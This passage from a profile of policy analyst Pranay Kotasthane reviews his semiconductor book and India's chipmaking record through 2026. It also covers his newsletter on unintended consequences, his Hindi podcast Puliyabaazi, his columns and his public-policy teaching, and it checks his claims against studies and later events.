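The authors call chips "meta-critical". Kotasthane had used the term in his Quad proposal to describe their importance to other technologies, and the book extends it to their importance in geopolitics and economics. Relations between the US and China have worsened, and Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, is caught between them. Production also depends on a few companies and places, so a drought in Taiwan or an earthquake in Japan can disrupt factories elsewhere. Kotasthane thinks governments became so interested in the industry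 because all of this happened at once.

To explain why governments pay for innovation, the book uses "creative insecurity", an idea from Mark Taylor, who studies the politics of innovation. A country is creatively insecure when military and economic threats from outside outweigh political and economic divisions at home. Research takes money from things voters want now, so a government will usually spend heavily on it only under pressure. The standard example is the US, which put large sums into education, research and space after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

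The Soviet Union shows the limits of this idea. It had at least as much reason to feel threatened, and it built a city, Zelenograd, for semiconductors. But officials gave scientists American chips to copy, funding rose and fell, and the military was almost the only customer. In the US, the armed forces could share the results of research they had paid for, and an antitrust case made AT&T, the telephone monopoly behind Bell Labs, give away about 7,000 patents. New companies could then compete for a growing civilian market.

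Creative insecurity may explain why a government spends, but not whether the spending works. Kotasthane largely accepts this. He told Varma that government-led programmes of this kind would fail nine times out of ten, and admitted that he found their successes hard to reconcile with his general distrust of state intervention.

### Siliconcraft and open hardware

The authors use "siliconcraft" to mean using semiconductors as a tool of foreign policy. They match a government's goals with the instruments it might use and the side effects it should expect. The table below follows Kotasthane's summary for Varma.

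| Aim | Possible instruments |
|---|---|
| Deny technology to an adversary | Export controls, limits on the movement of engineers, bans on military use, screening of investments |
| Stay ahead of an adversary | Partnerships, subsidies, recruitment of talent, economic coercion, industrial espionage, keeping the adversary dependent on one's own products |
| Make supply chains more resilient | Open-source hardware, mapping of suppliers, spare capacity shared with partners |

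He also named a fourth aim, influencing an adversary's citizens, but gave no examples. The framework describes what states may do without recommending any of it, and is mainly useful for making the side effects explicit. For instance, Kotasthane expected a US ban on TSMC supplying a Chinese company to work while TSMC could afford the lost sales, but in a slump TSMC would be tempted to make a quiet deal. A ban on military use is hard to police and reveals to the adversary exactly which chips it needs to learn to make.

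Kumar found the table useful but wanted more about existing partnerships. Companies from friendly countries still compete with one another, and he thought the authors should have considered how cooperation would change the relative power of the countries involved.

He also thought they expected too much of open-source hardware. Their main example is RISC-V, the free instruction set that Kotasthane had recommended to the Quad. Its foundation moved from the US to Switzerland in late 2019 because members feared American trade restrictions. The authors argue that the US government can do little to stop anyone using a public standard. Kumar agreed, but said open hardware was about where open software had been twenty years earlier. Hardware companies guard their designs closely, and a high-performance open chip would take a lot of money and expertise.

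Kumar is probably right about the timing. A free instruction set saves a company a licence fee and protects it from one kind of cut-off, but the company still has to design a processor, test it and find a fab to make it. Manchi was more cautious in conversation and told Varma that open design tools were good enough only for very basic chips.

### India's record in chipmaking

The book's chapter "India is an Enigma" divides India's efforts into three periods. In the first, the government made chips for itself. The state-owned Bharat Electronics began making transistors in 1959 and later made integrated circuits. Another state company, Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL), began production near Chandigarh in 1984 and was once only a few years behind the world's best.

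Both then fell behind. The cost of a new fab roughly doubles every four years, so a chipmaker needs large sales to pay for the next one. Orders from India's space and defence agencies were far too small, and tight import rules made it hard to buy equipment. Kotasthane particularly stresses the lack of competition. Officials saw two state chipmakers as a waste of money and told Bharat Electronics to stop, whereas Taiwan's state research organisation helped several rival companies develop. Miller added that Taiwan already had a large business in assembling electronics and chips, while India was trying to build the top of a pyramid without the base.

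SCL also had bad luck. ThePrint's *Indira Gandhi, Zail Singh and a fire in Mohali* describes the huge fire at its plant in 1989. The fire set the company back badly, but it can't explain why Bharat Electronics fell behind too.

In the second period, after India opened its economy in 1991, the government hoped private companies would build fabs. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, recounts several missed chances. In the mid-1990s Texas Instruments, Kotasthane's future employer, offered to pay half the cost of a fab if the government paid the rest, but the government did not accept. Motorola and two other companies considered a partnership with SCL but gave up when officials took too long to choose. A 2007 incentive policy also failed, partly because it offered too little money, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is India Ready for Semiconductor Manufacturing*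 (2023).

Kotasthane and Manchi blame uncertain taxes and policies, poor infrastructure and high trade barriers. A fab may take five years to earn anything, so investors need to trust that the rules will last. India's attempt to tax the telecoms company Vodafone retrospectively gave investors reason to doubt that they would.

The third period began with a $10 billion incentive programme in December 2021. The government now pays its share of a project upfront instead of reimbursing it later. The authors told Outlook Business in *$10 Billion Bet* that this avoids the older problems without solving them. Public money covered about 70% of the first large project, an assembly and testing plant for the American company Micron, which suggests that investors were still hard to attract.

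### Many designers, few Indian-owned chips

Design went much better because it needs engineers more than machines or imports. Texas Instruments opened its Bengaluru centre in 1985, and most of the world's large chip companies followed. India now has about 20% of the world's chip designers, or more than 125,000 people, according to ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank.

Most of them work for foreign companies, though, either directly or through Indian firms that supply engineers for particular projects. The employer or client usually owns the resulting design. Kotasthane and Manchi write that by 2010 India was ahead of China in the complexity of its chip designs and in patent filings, but Indian companies owned little of that intellectual property.

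Kotasthane expects this to change slowly, as it did in software, when engineers who have learned to develop products at multinationals leave to start their own companies. He supported opening India's design subsidies to foreign-owned firms for this reason, and because the scheme had selected only seven companies by July 2023 against a goal of a hundred. This route is plausible, but he worked at Texas Instruments more than twenty years after the company came to India, and the country still had few chip products of its own a decade after he left. Kumar wanted a big push in research and development and was disappointed that two former chip engineers hadn't mapped the design industry in more detail.

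The book also calls this talent India's only potential geopolitical lever in semiconductors, though an extract published in Scroll, *A new book examines how India can set up new and world-class semiconductor facilities*, describes the lever as indirect. A government can refuse to export a machine, but it can't easily order engineers to stop working for Intel, and doing so would mostly hurt its own citizens.

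### The roadmap, and Indian fabs in 2026

Kotasthane and Manchi want a twenty-year roadmap instead of one-year plans. They recommend more public research funding to encourage private research, better infrastructure, low tariffs among a group of partner countries, and a fab for older chips. Kotasthane himself ranks design first. He told Varma that a fab would be good to have but that going without one would be no disaster, because India would need thirty or forty years to become expert at running one.

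They were more excited about assembly and testing, for which India has plenty of workers. So far this has been good advice. Stan (2026) reported in *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* that an $870 million assembly plant had opened with capacity for 200 million chips a year. By September, the first phase of the national programme had reached commercial production, according to *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

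The first commercial fab is taking longer. Tata Electronics is building it in Dholera, Gujarat, with technology from Taiwan's PSMC. The minister in charge expects the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

The book recommended starting with a 40-nanometre process, then about fifteen years old. Kumar preferred 28 nanometres because it is more efficient and has more uses. Tata also promised 28, but Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, wrote that production would begin at 90. That is a less advanced process than either the authors or their reviewer proposed, which supports the authors' caution. It needn't fail commercially, because mature chips are in demand. Tata has agreed to prepare to make the Dutch company Nexperia's power transistors, according to Webindia123's *Global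 Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

The authors were probably too pessimistic about trade barriers. They thought tariffs were a major reason Taiwanese companies stayed away, yet PSMC came, and Japanese suppliers such as Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical have signed up. Generous subsidies no doubt helped. The suppliers' park at Dholera is also due to become a special economic zone, which would spare suppliers some duties without the general tariff cuts the authors wanted.

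Their oddest recommendation was to put new money into SCL so that the armed forces would have a trusted source of chips. Kumar pointed out that this contradicted their own findings and that a private fab in India could do the job more efficiently. Kotasthane told Varma that "government should never run semiconductor companies". The best defence of the recommendation is that military orders may be too small to interest a commercial fab, and India won't have one in production before 2028. The government is in effect following the book's recommendation. Mittal and Bhandari (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, examined the government's plan to modernise SCL, which had helped develop the Vikram 32 processor that Prime Minister Narendra Modi unveiled that year. Upgrading SCL for such work is reasonable, as long as nobody expects it to become a commercial chipmaker.

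### The forecast for the supply chain

In the last chapter, the authors predict that countries will separate some of their high-technology industries, that technology companies will move closer to their own governments, and that friendly countries will cooperate more. They also think rivalry could produce unexpected breakthroughs. But they expect the billions in new subsidies to diversify the supply chain only slightly, and they expect governments to realise eventually that depending on one another for chips is a benefit.

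In *Geo-economics on the frontline*, a review for the newspaper Business Standard, Bhattacharjee (2023) reported reading the book in one sitting but thought it left the future "somewhat undecided". Kumar, however, considered this chapter the best in the book and found its conclusions hard to dispute. Bhattacharjee has a point, because the authors don't explain what would make governments return from rivalry to interdependence. Kotasthane suggested to Varma that the next slump could do so, because American suppliers will need Chinese customers again.

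The forecast about diversification has held up well so far. India has added assembly plants and a fab that hasn't yet produced a wafer, which is progress for India but a small change in world supply. TSMC has opened fabs in Arizona and Japan, though it still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. But many subsidised fabs are unfinished, and three years is a short time in this industry. Governments show less sign of learning to value interdependence. Kotasthane told Varma in 2023 that he didn't expect that for at least two to four years, and the US and its partners have since formed Pax Silica.

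## Newsletter, podcast, columns and teaching

Besides his books and policy papers, Kotasthane writes or records something for the public nearly every week. He was reviewing books for a newspaper by 2014, started a Hindi-Urdu podcast in 2018 and was co-writing an English newsletter by 2020. In much of this work he repeats a few ideas that he also teaches, above all that good intentions are a poor guide to what a policy will do.

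### Anticipating the Unintended

*Anticipating the Unintended* is a free newsletter that comes out most weeks. Kotasthane writes it with Raghu S. Jaitley, his co-author on *Missing in Action*, who signs as RSJ. They call it a "thought letter" on policy ideas, foreign affairs and global politics, seen from India. Each usually signs his own essays, and editions often end with reading and listening recommendations. The page for the audio version, which runs to January 2024, lists more than 8,000 subscribers. By mid-2026 the newsletter had published more than 300 editions and had over 13,000 subscribers.

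The name comes from a remark Kotasthane heard in a lecture by the political scientist Pratap Bhanu Mehta, that "not everything that is unintended is unanticipated". Governments often excuse a policy's harm as unintended, as if nobody could have foreseen it. Kotasthane thinks basic economics is often enough to foresee it. His usual example is the price of heart stents, the small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open.

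India capped stent prices in February 2017. The price of the drug-coated type fell from about ₹121,000 to ₹31,080, The Hindu reported, and officials estimated that patients could save ₹4,450 crore (44.5 billion rupees) a year. Manufacturers soon tried to withdraw some stents, as one would expect from Kotasthane's argument to Amit Varma on The Seen and the Unseen. The cap was the same for all drug-coated stents, so companies had little reason to keep selling the costlier ones. According to Business Standard, the government then used an emergency clause to make them keep supplying every type.

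But Kotasthane exaggerated when he told Varma that stents had "disappeared". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported a study in which 43% more patients in Maharashtra had stents fitted after prices fell, and the lower price helped poorer people in particular. In *Did India's price policy for coronary stents create unintended consequences?*, Deo, Tyagi and colleagues (2022) analysed nearly 26,000 insurance claims in Karnataka to see whether hospitals were making up for lost profit in other ways. Procedures using stents rose by 6%, and by 28% relative to bypass surgery, according to Deccan Herald's *Angioplasties shoot up due to price cap, says research on insurance claims*. Some hospitals may have been doing more procedures to recover profit, but more patients could also afford the treatment, which was the purpose of the cap. Manufacturers did try to leave, as economists would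 expect, but that alone doesn't settle whether the cap was a mistake.

### Sorting the consequences

Kotasthane had worked on the distinction before he used it in the newsletter's title. *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) built on work by Frank de Zwart, a social scientist. De Zwart had complained that scholars treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms and so lose sight of the harms that officials expect and accept. He sorted consequences into a table with four cells and left one empty, because he thought nobody could intend a result without anticipating it.

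Singh and Kotasthane filled the empty cell by considering quantities. Suppose a government expects a vaccination drive to prevent 1,000 deaths and it prevents 1,300. Officials intended to save lives, but they didn't anticipate the last 300. The modified table looks like this:

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The planned benefits | Harms that officials expected |
| **Unanticipated** | Benefits beyond the amount planned | Known harms that proved larger than expected, harms of a kind nobody expected, and benefits of a kind nobody expected |

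They express the last cell as *D = (d′ + d″) − d*, where *d′* is the amount by which officials underestimated known harms, *d″* is the harm nobody thought of, and *d* is the unexpected benefit. As an example of *d*, they suggest that India's demonetisation, the sudden cancellation of most of its banknotes in 2016, might have encouraged digital payments.

The table has a place for benefits that exceed the plan but not for benefits that fall short of it, which is probably the most common way for a policy to disappoint. Singh and Kotasthane criticised de Zwart for assuming that unintended effects are always bad, yet their own cell for anticipated side effects contains only harms.

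The table still helps show what Kotasthane objects to in the stent case. If officials never considered that companies might leave, the withdrawals belong in the bottom right cell. He complains that an hour with an economics textbook would have moved them to the top right. Psychologists have some evidence that a little effort helps. In research described in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Consequences People Don't See Coming (But Probably Should)*, participants considering a complete campus alcohol ban realised, when they thought about what could go wrong, that more students might drive elsewhere to drink.

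Other effects are much harder to foresee. Kotasthane traces part of Delhi's smog to the government's guaranteed price for rice. The guarantee encouraged farmers in Punjab to grow rice, which needs a lot of water. To save groundwater, a 2009 law made them plant it later. They now have only a few weeks between the rice harvest and the next sowing, so they burn their leftover straw at about the same time. Kotasthane accepts that nobody in the 1960s could have predicted the smog. Varma thought officials could at least have predicted that a guaranteed price would distort the market. That is a more realistic standard, because economic reasoning predicts a policy's first effects much better than its later ones.

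### Sports shops and rare earths

The newsletter also covers policies with unexpected benefits. In a December 2023 edition, Kotasthane chose the opening of retail to foreign investment as his favourite Indian sports policy. It allowed the French chain Decathlon to open its own shops in India, where amateur players previously had little choice of equipment. He wanted readers to stop assuming that only a sports ministry can make sports policy. He admitted that he knew of no proper study of the gains, and he did not discuss any losses to the small shops that compete with Decathlon.

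In *#329 Look Ahead*, from January 2026, Kotasthane disputed the belief that China's control of rare earths gives it leverage nobody can counter. Rare earths are a group of metals used in the magnets of electric cars and fighter jets, among other things. In response, he cited three earlier scares, over cobalt, tungsten and mercury.

In the 1970s the United States needed cobalt for jet engines and imported almost all its supply, mostly from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. When rebels occupied the mining regions, the price rose sharply. Mines in Canada, Brazil and Australia expanded, engine makers switched to other alloys and materials, and users found ways to use less. Governments built stockpiles and guaranteed purchases. Congo still produces over 70% of the world's cobalt, but governments stopped worrying about the supply.

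Tungsten is a closer parallel, because China deliberately cut off exports to the United States during the Korean War. The US government guaranteed American miners about four times the old Chinese price, and within three years they were producing three times what the government required. Kotasthane expects rare earths to follow the same course, helped by smuggling. Chinese rare earth oxides sell in Europe for at least three times their price in China, so some Chinese firms will evade the controls.

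He predicted that China would lose its geopolitical leverage from rare earths by December 2028. It would still be the largest producer, but it would have stopped adding export controls and begun to relax the existing ones. He makes the same argument against American controls on AI chips, and it is to his credit that he applies it to China as well. The weak point is his test, because China might relax its controls as part of a trade deal, in which case the leverage would have worked. China could also cut prices for a few years to bankrupt new foreign mines, unless governments guarantee those mines a price, as the US did for tungsten.

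Putting a date on the claim was typical. RSJ publishes a list of predictions every January and has graded earlier ones. He has described generic predictions as Kotasthane's "pet peeve". Readers also check RSJ's predictions. One objected that he had predicted in his 2026 list that the opposition Congress party would both benefit from elections in two states and come close to a split in the same year.

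### Puliyabaazi and the case for Hindi

Kotasthane and Saurabh Chandra, a technology entrepreneur, released the first episode of their podcast, *Puliyabaazi*, on 14 January 2018. Khyati Pathak, who drew *We, the Citizens*, now hosts it with them. A *puliya* is a small bridge over a drain or stream, where friends might sit after a party and discuss how to solve the world's problems. The hosts call such talk *puliyabaazi*. They had made 246 episodes by July 2024 and now also publish on video.

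The hosts chose Hindi because they wanted to be able to discuss public policy, technology and philosophy in that language. They told Mint Lounge, in an interview quoted in the Takshashila Institution's *Puliyabaazi by Pranay Kotasthane, Saurabh Chandra & Khyati P featured*, that they could talk easily about films or politics in everyday Hindustani but slipped into English as soon as a conversation became technical.

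The first *Puliyabaazi* episode was a 48-minute discussion of artificial intelligence, described in its notes as "two engineering geeks" explaining the subject in simple language. Later episodes often feature a guest expert. In one on India's foreign policy, the analyst and author Dhruva Jaishankar discussed India's diplomatic capacity, its role in its neighbourhood, how to deal with China, and whether American policies would outlast Donald Trump. Other guests have discussed the market for legal services and the incentives that slow down India's courts.

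The hosts expected listeners mainly from small towns, but well-off city people also took to the podcast, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Scroll.in Features Puliyabaazi Podcast*. This suggests that many bilingual Indians felt the same gap as the hosts. But because these city listeners could presumably have followed the same discussion in English, the podcast's popularity doesn't show that it has brought policy to people who can't follow it in English.

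The hosts also use English words. One recent episode is titled *क्योंकि SaaS भी कभी Moat थी। Will AI Eat the Software Industry?* The Hindi half means "because SaaS was once a moat too" and plays on the name of a famous television soap about mothers-in-law. *Saas* is Hindi for mother-in-law and SaaS is software that companies rent out online, so listeners need both languages to get the joke. "Moat" is business slang for protection from competitors.

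### Technopolitik and the columns

*Technopolitik*, the newsletter of the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, covers only the programme's subjects and had reached its 49th issue by June 2023. Kotasthane's name is on its podcast feed, but his colleagues wrote most of the articles in that spring's issues, on topics such as TikTok's handling of American data, quantum computing and the use of AI in policing.

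In one of them, Saurabh Todi proposed that the Quad countries set up a biomanufacturing hub in India, where they would invest in infrastructure, train workers and collaborate on projects. Kotasthane had taken much the same approach to chips two years earlier. A special issue presented Shailesh Chitnis's plan for BharatAI, a private Indian laboratory that would build large AI models with roughly $250 million over five years. Chitnis wanted private investors to fund it because he thought Indian industry should not wait for a government roadmap.

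Kotasthane's newspaper work started with foreign policy. His author page at Business Standard lists ten pieces between May 2014 and November 2018, most of them book reviews, on Tibet, the Pashtuns, Russia, West Asia and Pakistan's nuclear programme. Reviewing *The ASEAN Miracle* in January 2018, he found its proposition intriguing but thought it might overstate its case for the group of Southeast Asian countries. In July 2014, after an international tribunal largely upheld Bangladesh's claim in its maritime boundary dispute with India, he wrote an opinion piece on what India should learn from the ruling.

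By the Covid-19 pandemic, he was writing columns on chips. In "China's silicon rush: A reality check", for the South China Morning Post, he argued that China's state-backed funds might attract private money and produce a few leading companies but were unlikely to make the country self-sufficient in chips soon. He has been right so far. A year after that column, he said much the same about the subsidies other governments were planning.

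He now also writes for India's World, a foreign-policy magazine. In a January 2026 article for the magazine, reprinted in that month's newsletter, he and Tannmay Kumarr Baid blamed a tariff dispute for India's absence from the launch of the US-led grouping Pax Silica a month earlier. Some commentators had taken the absence as a sign that India hardly mattered in semiconductors, but he and Baid pointed out that India had also joined an earlier minerals partnership late. Kotasthane had already predicted that India would join Pax Silica, which it soon did.

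Kotasthane and Baid were less convincing when they called India "indispensable" because of its foreign-owned design centres. The owners would lobby against leaving India out, but that gives the Indian government less bargaining power than the word implies.

### What he teaches

Kotasthane teaches public policy, international relations and public finance on Takshashila's graduate and postgraduate programmes, according to the Hinrich Foundation. He tells students that they can't avoid economics, whatever field they work in, and gives them a procedure for deciding what a government should do. They first ask which of five things has gone wrong in the market: harm to outsiders, benefits to outsiders, a seller with too much power, one side knowing more than the other, or public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they pay. They then consider whether the government should produce something,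 pay for it or regulate it, three options he takes from the economists Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah.

A vaccine dose is a private good that also protects other people, though many people assume it is a public good that the state should make. Kotasthane would therefore have the state pay for people's doses and leave production to companies. This is a sensible starting point, but paying for doses is not enough if factories can't make them quickly. In 2020 several governments also paid manufacturers in advance to expand.

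Kotasthane asks students to give up some common beliefs before they study public policy. He made a video about them, the Takshashila Institution's *8 things to unlearn before learning public policy*, and went through the list with Varma.

| Belief to unlearn | Kotasthane's answer |
|---|---|
| Good intentions make good policy | Bombay banned alcohol to curb drinking and made its smugglers rich |
| The policy was good but the implementation was bad | Planning the implementation is part of making the policy |
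| Politics is disgusting | If everyone else stays away, only partisans remain |
| A policy that does some good is worth having | Even the worst policy helps someone, so count the costs too |
| You should always defend your view of the world | People's motives are complex, and a view that never changes teaches you nothing |
| Economics means capitalism against socialism | Economics is about how people behave when resources are scarce |
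| What I have seen work will work everywhere | Memory misleads, and one village is not the whole country |
| A rupee of public spending costs society a rupee | Raising the money has costs of its own |

In *5 beliefs to let go of before learning public policy*, an extract from *Missing in Action*, Kotasthane and Jaitley shorten the list and soften the point about implementation. Kotasthane had told Varma that if the implementation fails, the policy is bad. In the book, he and Jaitley ask only that governments foresee "at least some" of the difficulties. The softer version is better because even a careful plan can run into problems that nobody could have foreseen.

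Varma had a deeper objection to weighing costs and benefits. He argued that society is so complex that people who claim to add up all the effects of a policy mostly confirm their own biases, and that some rights should not be weighed against other things at all. He thought demonetisation was wrong whatever it achieved, because it was an assault on property. Kotasthane replied that analysts should count costs to the whole of society and notice who bears them, which improves the calculation but doesn't answer the objection about rights.

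### Opportunity cost and public money

Opportunity cost is the idea Kotasthane most wants people to apply to government. A state that spends ₹100 crore on a statue gives up the clinics the money could have built. He described an experiment on this to Varma without naming it, but his description matches the experiment in Persson and Tinghög's *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* (2020).

Persson and Tinghög asked 957 people, drawn from the Swedish public and international experts on setting health care priorities, to act as policymakers and decide whether to invest in a public health programme. They reminded some participants that the money could pay for other health programmes instead. The reminder made participants six to ten percentage points less likely to invest, although it should have made no difference to anyone who already had the alternatives in mind.

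Kotasthane remembered the study's other finding, about people's own money, as simpler than it was. The researchers found no overall effect in private spending, which surprised them. But younger participants neglected opportunity cost in their own purchases too, while the effect was reversed among older ones. The study supports the finding about public money more strongly than the contrast he draws with private money.

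The last belief on his list concerns a further cost of public spending. Taxes discourage some useful work and trade, so society loses more than the government collects. Citing Kelkar and Shah, Kotasthane puts the full cost in India at about three times the sum spent, so a ₹5,000 crore project should bring at least ₹15,000 crore in benefits. That multiplier is high, since estimates for rich countries are usually well below two. The argument depends heavily on this uncertain number, because a project that fails at three might easily pass at one and a half.

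He also wants students to study successes, and his favourite is the pension reform of 2004. India's central government moved from a fixed pension for its employees to a scheme in which employee and government each pay in 10% of salary and the pension depends on what the fund earns. Unions would normally have fought such a change, but it applied only to people not yet hired, and there was little protest. Kotasthane uses the case to show that a good policy needs a plan for the people who stand to lose.

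The employees who lost out eventually organised. The reformers had anticipated union opposition in 2004, but not this later opposition. As the new recruits became a larger share of the workforce, several states went back to the old pensions, and in 2024 the central government approved a scheme that again guarantees long-serving employees half their final pay. Most of this happened after Kotasthane spoke in 2021.
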